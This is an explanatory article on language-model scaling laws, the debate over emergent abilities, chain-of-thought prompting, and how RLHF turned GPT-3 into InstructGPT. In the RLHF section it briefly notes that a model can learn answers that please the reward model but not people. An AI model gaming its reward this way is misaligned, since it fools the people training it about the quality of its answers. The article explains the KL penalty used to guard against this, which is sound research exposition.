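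Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and used three methods to find the best combination for a given amount of compute. All three suggested that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow roughly 3.2-fold, the square root of ten.

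The researchers then tested the claim by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training data, and took about the same compute. Chinchilla's average score on MMLU was 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Its smaller size also made it cheaper to run. The comparison with Gopher was not perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text.

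| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-7B (2023) | 7 billion | about 2 trillion | about 290 |

The last row is a small model from Meta, and its number of tokens follows from Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. It does not contradict Hoffmann and colleagues, whose rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but does not include the cost of running the model each time someone uses it. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that this cost can make it sensible to train a model below the most efficient size. The company spends more on training than it needs to for that level of loss, but saves money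 on each use.

### What later work changed

Two studies from 2024 examined why the two groups disagreed. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced an early version of Kaplan's result, in which the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88, and then corrected one choice at a time. Counting the operations in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the parameters change only slightly, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser lowered it to 0.52, close to Hoffmann's 0.50. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explained most of the difference with a simulation. It used Hoffmann's formula but, like Kaplan, used small models and left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. This gave an exponent close to Kaplan's final 0.73. Both explanations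 suggest that Kaplan's advice resulted from small models and a few technical choices.

Hoffmann's work contained an error too. Their third method fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third as it sees more text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fit described them badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The corrected formula is:

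L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

This version agrees with the other two methods and supports about 20 tokens per parameter, so the correction strengthened the main conclusion.

The corrected formula also predicts that a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by a smaller percentage when the starting run is larger. For a run of about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, the predicted fall is about 10%, close to their 11%. Starting from Chinchilla's compute, it is only about 3%, because most of the remaining loss is the part that no model can remove. The rest still shrinks by about a third with each tenfold increase. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds nearly the same rate, with the removable loss proportional to compute to the power −1/6.

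A fall of a few percent in total loss can therefore matter a lot. For models of Gopher's and Chinchilla's sizes, the corrected formula gives losses of about 2.00 and 1.97. The difference is just over 1%, yet Chinchilla scored nearly eight percentage points higher on MMLU.

Researchers are still revising the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, point out that Hoffmann's version treats the benefits of size and data as independent, although increasing both together helps more than that formula predicts. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to an extra power, which cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests. For runs well beyond those used to fit the formulas, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own data, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's. The best balance between size and data is much less certain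 than the predicted loss. At the compute of today's largest models, the ratios of tokens to parameters recommended by the two formulas differ by a factor of 100.

These revisions mainly affect how best to use compute and cast little doubt on whether using more of it helps. In every version of the law, loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and even the older formula usually predicted the loss of larger models to within a few percent.

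### Getting more from the same compute

Progress also came from algorithmic efficiency, which compute figures leave out. It improves when researchers find a way to reach the same result with less compute, for example through better network design, optimisers or training data. Chinchilla is one example, since the corrected formula implies that a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with roughly half the compute.

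Gains from better software are difficult to measure across the whole field. In December 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate based on about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It used a statistical model to place the benchmarks and models on one scale of capability, the basis of its Epoch Capabilities Index. It then compared each leading model's position on the scale with its training compute, to separate gains from better software from gains from more compute. Epoch AI estimated that each year developers need about one-sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

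The estimate comes without a margin of error, and it calls for caution because it reduces a model's abilities to a single number and depends on benchmark results that other people collected under different conditions. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which would look like better software even if the model had not become more useful.

Epoch AI's earlier work points to a lower figure. In 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. If the remaining third came from algorithms, they contributed half as much as scale. Because these gains multiply, half of a fivefold yearly gain in compute is its square root, or about 2.2. Epoch AI measured faster compute growth for language models alone, about 9.5-fold a year, which gives about 3.1. This rough conversion suggests a range of about two- to sixfold a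 year.

How fast the field moved depends partly on how quickly training became more efficient. If compute grew fivefold each year, a twofold yearly gain in efficiency would have the same effect as a tenfold yearly increase in compute, and a sixfold gain would have the same effect as a thirtyfold increase. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, counts more efficient training as part of scale, along with higher spending and better chips, and calls scale by far the biggest factor in the improvement of language models.

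### What was not steady

Ten-year averages smooth out several abrupt changes. The steady trend only began around 2010. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) divides the history of machine learning since the 1950s into a period before deep learning, a deep-learning period and a period of very large models. Computing power grew much more slowly in the first period than it has since.

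The move from recurrent networks to transformers was a one-time design change. Kaplan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same text. The recurrent networks did as well as transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction can depend on something many sentences back. Larger transformers used this earlier text better than smaller ones did. From June 2017, when the transformer appeared, to May 2024, the compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year, roughly twice as fast as for notable AI models in general.

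Language models started out small compared with the largest AI systems, and Epoch AI thinks much of this growth was catching up. Growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, roughly when GPT-3 came out.

GPT-3 was the most striking step in this process. GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many and took about 160 times as much compute to train. At fivefold growth a year, that increase in compute would have taken more than three years, but OpenAI made it in 15 months. The step was much smaller compared with AI as a whole, because AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II, had used a third as much compute as GPT-3 seven months earlier.

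Faster chips made large training runs cheaper, but developers still had to decide to pay for them. Epoch AI suggests that before about 2018, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth in training compute among the largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and both the date and the size of the slowdown depend on which models it includes.

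The compute data also does not show whether growth sped up again later. For notable models as a group, Epoch AI found that no alternative clearly fitted better than a constant growth rate, but it could not rule out an acceleration. It estimated that compute grew 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of four to six. The largest known training run was still Grok 4's, a year after the model's release. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

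## How gradual improvement produces abrupt changes in test scores and usefulness

Loss fell smoothly as developers used more compute, but some abilities seemed to appear suddenly from one model to the next. Part of the reason is arithmetic that applies to any task with several steps.

### A task with ten steps

If a program must get all ten steps of a task right, and it gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table also gives the figures for a shorter and a longer task.

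| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |

The largest improvement in accuracy per step, from 50% to 80%, makes little difference to the ten-step task, which the program still fails nine times out of ten. Another 15 percentage points, to 95%, raise its success rate from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the finished tasks would think the program had been useless for a long time and then suddenly became good. Longer tasks require higher accuracy per step to reach this threshold effect. In a fifty-step task, a program that gets 95% of steps right still succeeds only 8% of the time.

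The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others. In the extreme case, a program gets every step right on 80% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy per step is 80%, and it completes 80% of tasks instead of the 11% expected if mistakes were independent. The more mistakes cluster, the more closely success on whole tasks follows accuracy per step, and the weaker the threshold effect.

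The calculation also assumes that every mistake is final. Suppose the program detects half of its mistakes and retries those steps once. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, it gets 88% of steps right (80%, plus half of the remaining 20% times 80%) and completes 28% of ten-step tasks. If it detected nine mistakes in ten, it would complete 56%, even though its first attempts were no more accurate. A program can therefore cross the threshold by getting better at checking its work. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular model.

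### The abilities that seemed to emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models failed at a task and large ones succeeded. It called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability. On a chart of score against training compute, the line stays near the score from random guessing and then rises well above it.

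In most of these tests, the model received a few solved examples in its input and no further training. The table gives the smallest model in each family that clearly beat chance. PaLM is a large language model from Google.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
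| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show that flat scores across smaller models don't rule out improvement at a larger scale. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the network's design was to blame and suggested a different one. But PaLM, which had the same basic design, later beat chance when Google scaled it up from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

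The scale at which an ability appeared also depended on the model family. Google's conversational model LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for the arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with 13 billion. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models that were larger than PaLM and trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain PaLM's advantage. They warned against treating the scale at which an ability appeared as a fixed property of that ability.

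These charts compare models of different sizes, not progress over time. The compute axis is logarithmic, so neighbouring points may be a factor of ten apart. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The public saw even fewer intermediate steps than the charts show. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, well below every threshold in the table. Anyone who went straight from GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3 would have seen three-digit and five-digit arithmetic appear at the same time, although a smaller version of GPT-3 could already handle the three-digit problems.

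The idea of emergence spread far beyond this list. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, notes that the paper has been cited more than 5,500 times and links it directly to the surprise at ChatGPT, when the whole field seemed to go through a "phase transition". In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change such as water freezing.

### The case that the jumps are a mirage

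Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could create some of the jumps. If a test gives a point only when the whole answer matches exactly, a model can improve a great deal before it earns any points. They measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks and found that it fell with model size even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick one option.

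Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that scoring explained much more. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, won an award at NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. It starts from the same arithmetic as the ten-step task, with tokens in place of steps. By the definition of loss, the model gave the right token a probability of e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, then:

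accuracy ≈ (e^(−loss))^L = e^(−L × loss)

If the loss per token on a ten-token answer halves three times, from 0.44 to 0.22, 0.11 and 0.055, accuracy rises from 1% to 11%, 33% and 58%. Most of the gain in accuracy comes after the first halving. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not independent, as the formula assumes, but it still produced curves much like the published ones.

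They then tested the explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. The models came in four sizes, and the tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump at the largest size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to correct an answer. On this measure, performance improved steadily with model size.

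A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, which makes it look incapable. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" therefore tested models on many more problems. Every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as it would if a model had a fixed chance of getting each token right.

Jumps on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. The usual score gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong option stays at 35%. The model gets no credit, but a further rise to 36% would earn the full point. The Brier score avoids this jump by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from 100% for the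 right option and 0% for the others. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA this way on four BIG-bench tasks, its jumps disappeared too.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-bench appeared under one of two scoring methods, exact match or the standard multiple-choice score. This percentage would be more persuasive if it were compared with the share of all tests that use those methods. If most tests use them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

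The researchers also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

This shows that scoring alone can produce an apparent jump, but it is harder to show that scoring produced all the published ones. The arithmetic experiment tested four GPT-3 models, the two largest of which had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Although the four results fit a smooth curve, an abrupt change could have occurred somewhere in that 26-fold gap. Outside researchers had no access to Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, so they couldn't rescore those models' answers.

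### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looked for abilities on which performance stays at chance even under smoother scoring. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each model roughly every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies twelve tests. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

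On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The 28 smaller models, which had less training, stayed near chance on all four.

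Models of different sizes did about equally well on a test when they had the same loss. This helps explain why the scale at which abilities emerged varied so much between model families, since a smaller model with more or better training data can reach the same loss as a larger one. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears.

To check the mirage explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The probability measure still stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but they argue that this improvement does not show whether the models could answer the questions.

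Du and colleagues base their argument on two imaginary models that ignore the question. The first always puts 100% on option A, and the second puts 25% on each of the four options. If each letter is right equally often, the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75 (lower is better). A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by learning not to favour one letter. In their experiment, the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold. They think the same problem affects the LaMDA result, where by their calculation only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks. That calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

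Scores stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, then climbed gradually as it continued to fall. Du and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing scoring for the maths problems, so the multiplication of errors could still explain those two curves. The threshold of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it can't be applied to other models.

Du and colleagues think that MMLU scores stayed flat for longer than scores on RACE, a reading test, because MMLU is harder. It requires knowledge from many school and university subjects, whereas RACE supplies the text that contains the answer. Failure to grasp the multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain the delay, since the models improved from the start on RACE, which has a similar format.

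### Identical training, different results

Most charts of emergence show one model of each size, because training a large model many times would cost too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used small models so they could repeat the training hundreds of times. The runs had the same design and settings but different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, including the network's starting parameters.

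In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some training runs produced a model that had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, others produced one that largely failed, and few results fell in between.

As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. A chart with one run per size can easily show the same jump. Suppose the chance of acquiring a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size might well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill needs a model of the third size. In the experiments, some random seeds produced an abrupt curve and others a nearly straight one.

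Zhao and colleagues also recorded the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously, and the runs still formed two groups, so strict scoring did not cause the split. Size also had a somewhat abrupt effect. No network with fewer than three layers learned the general method, while some with three layers did. But networks had to be larger than this before most runs succeeded.

To test the idea on real language models, the researchers took two small ones from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced the parameters in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained them further, with 80 runs for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most runs of the smaller model scored almost zero because they did not produce valid answers. At 10%, the runs split between almost zero and at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.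 Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The larger model reliably reached that level with only 10% MMLU.

This experiment is less convincing than the one on addition because the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to give a valid answer at all, and because the runs shared nearly all their starting parameters. Training a large model from scratch might give either more or less consistent results.

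*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one starting parameter by about one ten-billionth can have as much effect as choosing new values for all of them. Havlík considers the argument about scoring irrelevant because he thinks the abilities arise from the interaction of many simple parts, however researchers measure them.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it acquires a skill. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the input. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this,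 but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

Within a single training run, the probability the model gave to the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, a pass mark could not have created the jump. At the same time, parts of the network that had spread their attention almost evenly over the input began to focus on particular tokens, such as the previous one. Imposing the later copy's attention patterns on the earlier copy produced most of the improvement, so the obstacle had been learning which tokens to attend to.

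Their models were tiny compared with GPT-3, and the tasks were very simple. The jumps also happened during training, while Wei and colleagues had compared finished models. But larger models learned these patterns earlier and more reliably, which could explain why some skills are missing from small finished models and present in large ones.

### Which claims survive

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that an abrupt rise in a score does not prove an abrupt change in the model. Their explanation fits the arithmetic results well, and even Wei and colleagues had found progress in the loss that the scores hid. But scoring does not explain everything. Schaeffer came close to saying it does when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", though the paper explicitly left open the possibility that language models can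 have emergent abilities.

The basic observation of Wei and colleagues also holds, since some scores stay at chance over a wide range of models and can't be used to predict when they will rise. Changing the scoring method does not fully solve this problem. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the mirage paper does not explain when a given metric will show an abrupt improvement. The results on loss and random seeds do undermine a common reading of the charts, that each ability appears at a particular model size, because training data also matters, as does random variation near the threshold.

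*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which ones reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the case for calling an ability emergent is strongest when researchers have found an internal mechanism and shown that it causes the behaviour. For most of the 137 abilities Wei listed, nobody has done this.

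### A technique that paid off mainly in larger models

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The user puts a few solved problems in the input, with the working shown, and the model imitates them without further training. For the problem about Ben's twelve eggs, it might write that twelve minus two is ten, that half of ten is five, and that five are left.

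Writing out the steps helps because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in a row before it produces the next token. Once the model has written down that ten eggs remain, it can use this result in the next calculation.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought and did worse than when they answered directly. Large models benefited more on more complicated problems. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, notes that the technique could bring dramatic gains on tasks where results from ordinary prompting improved only smoothly with model size.

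Compounding errors may explain why the technique could go from harmful to helpful. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of problem correctly 20% of the time when it replies at once, and the written solution takes five steps. If the model gets 60% of steps right, it gets all five right only 8% of the time, so writing out the solution makes things worse. If it gets 90% of steps right, the written solution succeeds 59% of the time. The two methods break even at about 72% per step. These numbers are illustrative, since the real accuracy of each step varies from problem to problem.

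The figure of 100 billion parameters applies to prompting the models of 2022 and is not a minimum for reasoning in steps. Wei and colleagues list an experiment in which a model with only 40 million parameters, trained on worked examples, did better at eight-digit addition when it wrote out its working. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), another survey, suggests that training on computer code may also help models to reason in steps. Later developers trained models specifically to reason this way. The reasoning models that Berti and colleagues discuss get further training by trial and error and use extra computing power to work on a problem before they answer.

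Chain-of-thought prompting also produced sudden progress without a new model. GPT-3 had existed since 2020, but when users prompted it this way, it could, without any change to its parameters, compete on some reasoning tests with systems that developers had trained specially for those tests.

### When only a complete answer is useful

Sanmi Koyejo, senior author of the mirage paper, thinks a nearly right answer deserves some credit. In Quanta Magazine's example, 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34. Jason Wei replied that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters.

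A researcher who wants to know whether models are improving should give partial credit, because it reveals progress that all-or-nothing scoring hides. But if a bill totals 378, an answer of 376 is no use to the person adding it up. The all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for that person, and a jump in it is a real change in what the model can do for them, even if nothing changed abruptly inside the model.

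We can only infer how far this applies to everyday use. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether people's judgments of a model's output have thresholds. But the request to move a dinner so that it fits the last meeting shows how a threshold could arise. An assistant has to find the meeting, read when it ends, find the dinner, choose a suitable time and make the change. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about a third of the time. With 95% accuracy on each step, it completes the task 77% of the time, and with 99% accuracy, 95% of the time. Few people would trust an assistant with their calendar if it failed two times in three, but many would probably trust one that failed one time in twenty.

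An unreliable system can still save time if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and checking the system's attempt takes five. If the attempt is wrong, the user has to do the whole task anyway. The average time with the system is then 5 + 30 × (1 − q) minutes, where q is the share of attempts that are right. The system saves time if q exceeds about 17%, or about 67% if checking takes 20 minutes. For a ten-step task, these thresholds correspond to about 84% and 96% accuracy per step. The same model could therefore become worth using for one task years before another of equal difficulty, because the first task's results are easier to check.

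Chatbots accept any request, and each kind of request has its own threshold for usefulness. Averaged over all of them, usefulness may rise quite smoothly. But each user mostly notices the few tasks they care about, and each of those may go from hopeless to useful between one version and the next. Someone who gives up after one failed attempt and returns two years later will notice an even bigger change.

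Computer code seems to fit the ten-step example, because one wrong line can stop a program from working. If each of 20 lines has a 95% chance of being right, the whole program works 36% of the time, and at 99% it works 82% of the time. But a programmer can run the code, read the error message and repair the line, or ask the model to do it. Code that is nearly right is therefore useful to programmers long before it is useful to people who can't program. This may be why programmers found ChatGPT helpful with their own code while Stack Overflow was banning its answers. Programmers could test a suggestion at once, whereas the website's readers and moderators had to check many answers they hadn't asked for.

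The example fits essays much less well. An essay has no single right answer, and one clumsy sentence does not spoil the rest, so its quality should rise more gradually as the model improves. There may still be a threshold for factual writing, where one invented event can ruin an otherwise good page, and perhaps another where readers can no longer tell that a program wrote it. GPT-3's news articles were already close to that second threshold in 2020. So multiplied errors probably explain little of the astonishment at ChatGPT's essays, and more of the change in tasks where every step had to be right.

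## How instruction tuning, public release and a chat interface changed what people saw

GPT-3 could already write convincing articles in 2020, but someone who asked it for one might not get it. The model continued whatever text it received, so it might add to the request instead of fulfilling it.

### What GPT-3 did with a plain question

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* showed GPT-3's response to a prompt (the text a user gives a model) that asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 instead produced four similar requests. The first was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," and the others were about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

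This is a reasonable prediction, because the prompt could easily come from a list of writing exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Pretraining did not favour a helpful answer over a likely continuation. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

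OpenAI picked this example to show off a better model, so we can't infer from it how often GPT-3 failed in this way. GPT-3 could answer questions if the user wrote the prompt well. When OpenAI (2020) first offered access, it explained that the model would try to match the pattern in the prompt, and that users could "program" it with a few examples. For the moon landing, a user could write two or three questions on other subjects, each with a simple answer. Adding the real question with its answer left blank then made an explanation the most likely continuation.

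Writing prompts that made GPT-3 follow instructions took practice. Two OpenAI researchers once competed to write the best opening text for this, and each spent an hour experimenting with the model. Few members of the public would have spent that long on a simple request.

### How human feedback trains a model to answer

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a pretrained model answer requests instead of continuing text. OpenAI used a form of it called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people's preferences between answers. Researchers had developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games, then used it to train language models to summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3 and a much wider range of tasks. OpenAI used a screening test to select the approximately 40 contractors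 who supplied the human judgments.

OpenAI first collected about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model, and the contractors wrote a good answer to each. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers, much as it had trained the model to predict web pages. After this training, the model was likely to continue a request by answering it.

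Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking provided several pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine.

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network with 6 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

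P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with the same reward each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, its chance is 88%. As in pretraining, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the actual outcome, which here is the person's choice.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors agreed with one another on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%.

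In the last step, the language model was trained on about 31,000 customer prompts without human answers. It wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of trial and error guided by a score is called reinforcement learning.

The danger is that the language model may find answers that please the reward model but not people. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty when the model moved too far from the version trained on example answers:

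score = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward, p_new is the probability the current model gives to its answer, p_old is the probability the earlier version gives to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 20 times as likely loses about 3β points. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original pretraining text, because otherwise the model got worse on several benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

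This tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. OpenAI argued that so little training could teach the model little that was new, and that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The model's behaviour outside its tuning data fits this view. More than 96% of that data was in English, yet the tuned model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about computer code. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting.

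### A small tuned model against GPT-3

OpenAI called the tuned models InstructGPT and made versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Contractors compared the models' answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training.

Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompts began with text from a competition among the researchers, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. A skilled user could therefore close part of the gap through prompting alone.

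InstructGPT was also better than GPT-3 at following explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks like summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

The comparison could have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the prompts for early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also had similar preferences. But none of the contractors who judged the responses had written those prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

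From GPT-3 to InstructGPT, usefulness rose much more than capability, in the terms used earlier. People could get a suitable answer more readily from the smallest InstructGPT than from GPT-3, but their preference for it doesn't mean that it knew more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

Standard benchmarks were poor at measuring what made InstructGPT better for customers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up about 18%. OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on two existing collections of benchmark tasks, FLAN and T0, and its contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five.

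### Who could use each model

OpenAI announced access to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020, but only through a private beta of its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its output. The company said it kept the model on its own computers because it needed revenue, most other organisations could not easily run such a large model, and it wanted to be able to cut off people who misused it.

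By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and it produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Many people had probably read GPT-3's output in another company's product without knowing its source.

One of those companies could in principle have built a general chatbot like ChatGPT, but OpenAI reviewed outside developers' applications before they went live. Its rules discouraged open-ended ones, which let people generate any text they liked, because it considered them especially easy to misuse.

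In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). Developers could also try the models by hand on a web page called the Playground.

| Date | Model | Who could use it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 | Approved users, through the API |
| January 2021 | Early InstructGPT | API customers, as a beta |
| 18 November 2021 | GPT-3 and early InstructGPT | Developers in supported countries, without a waiting list |
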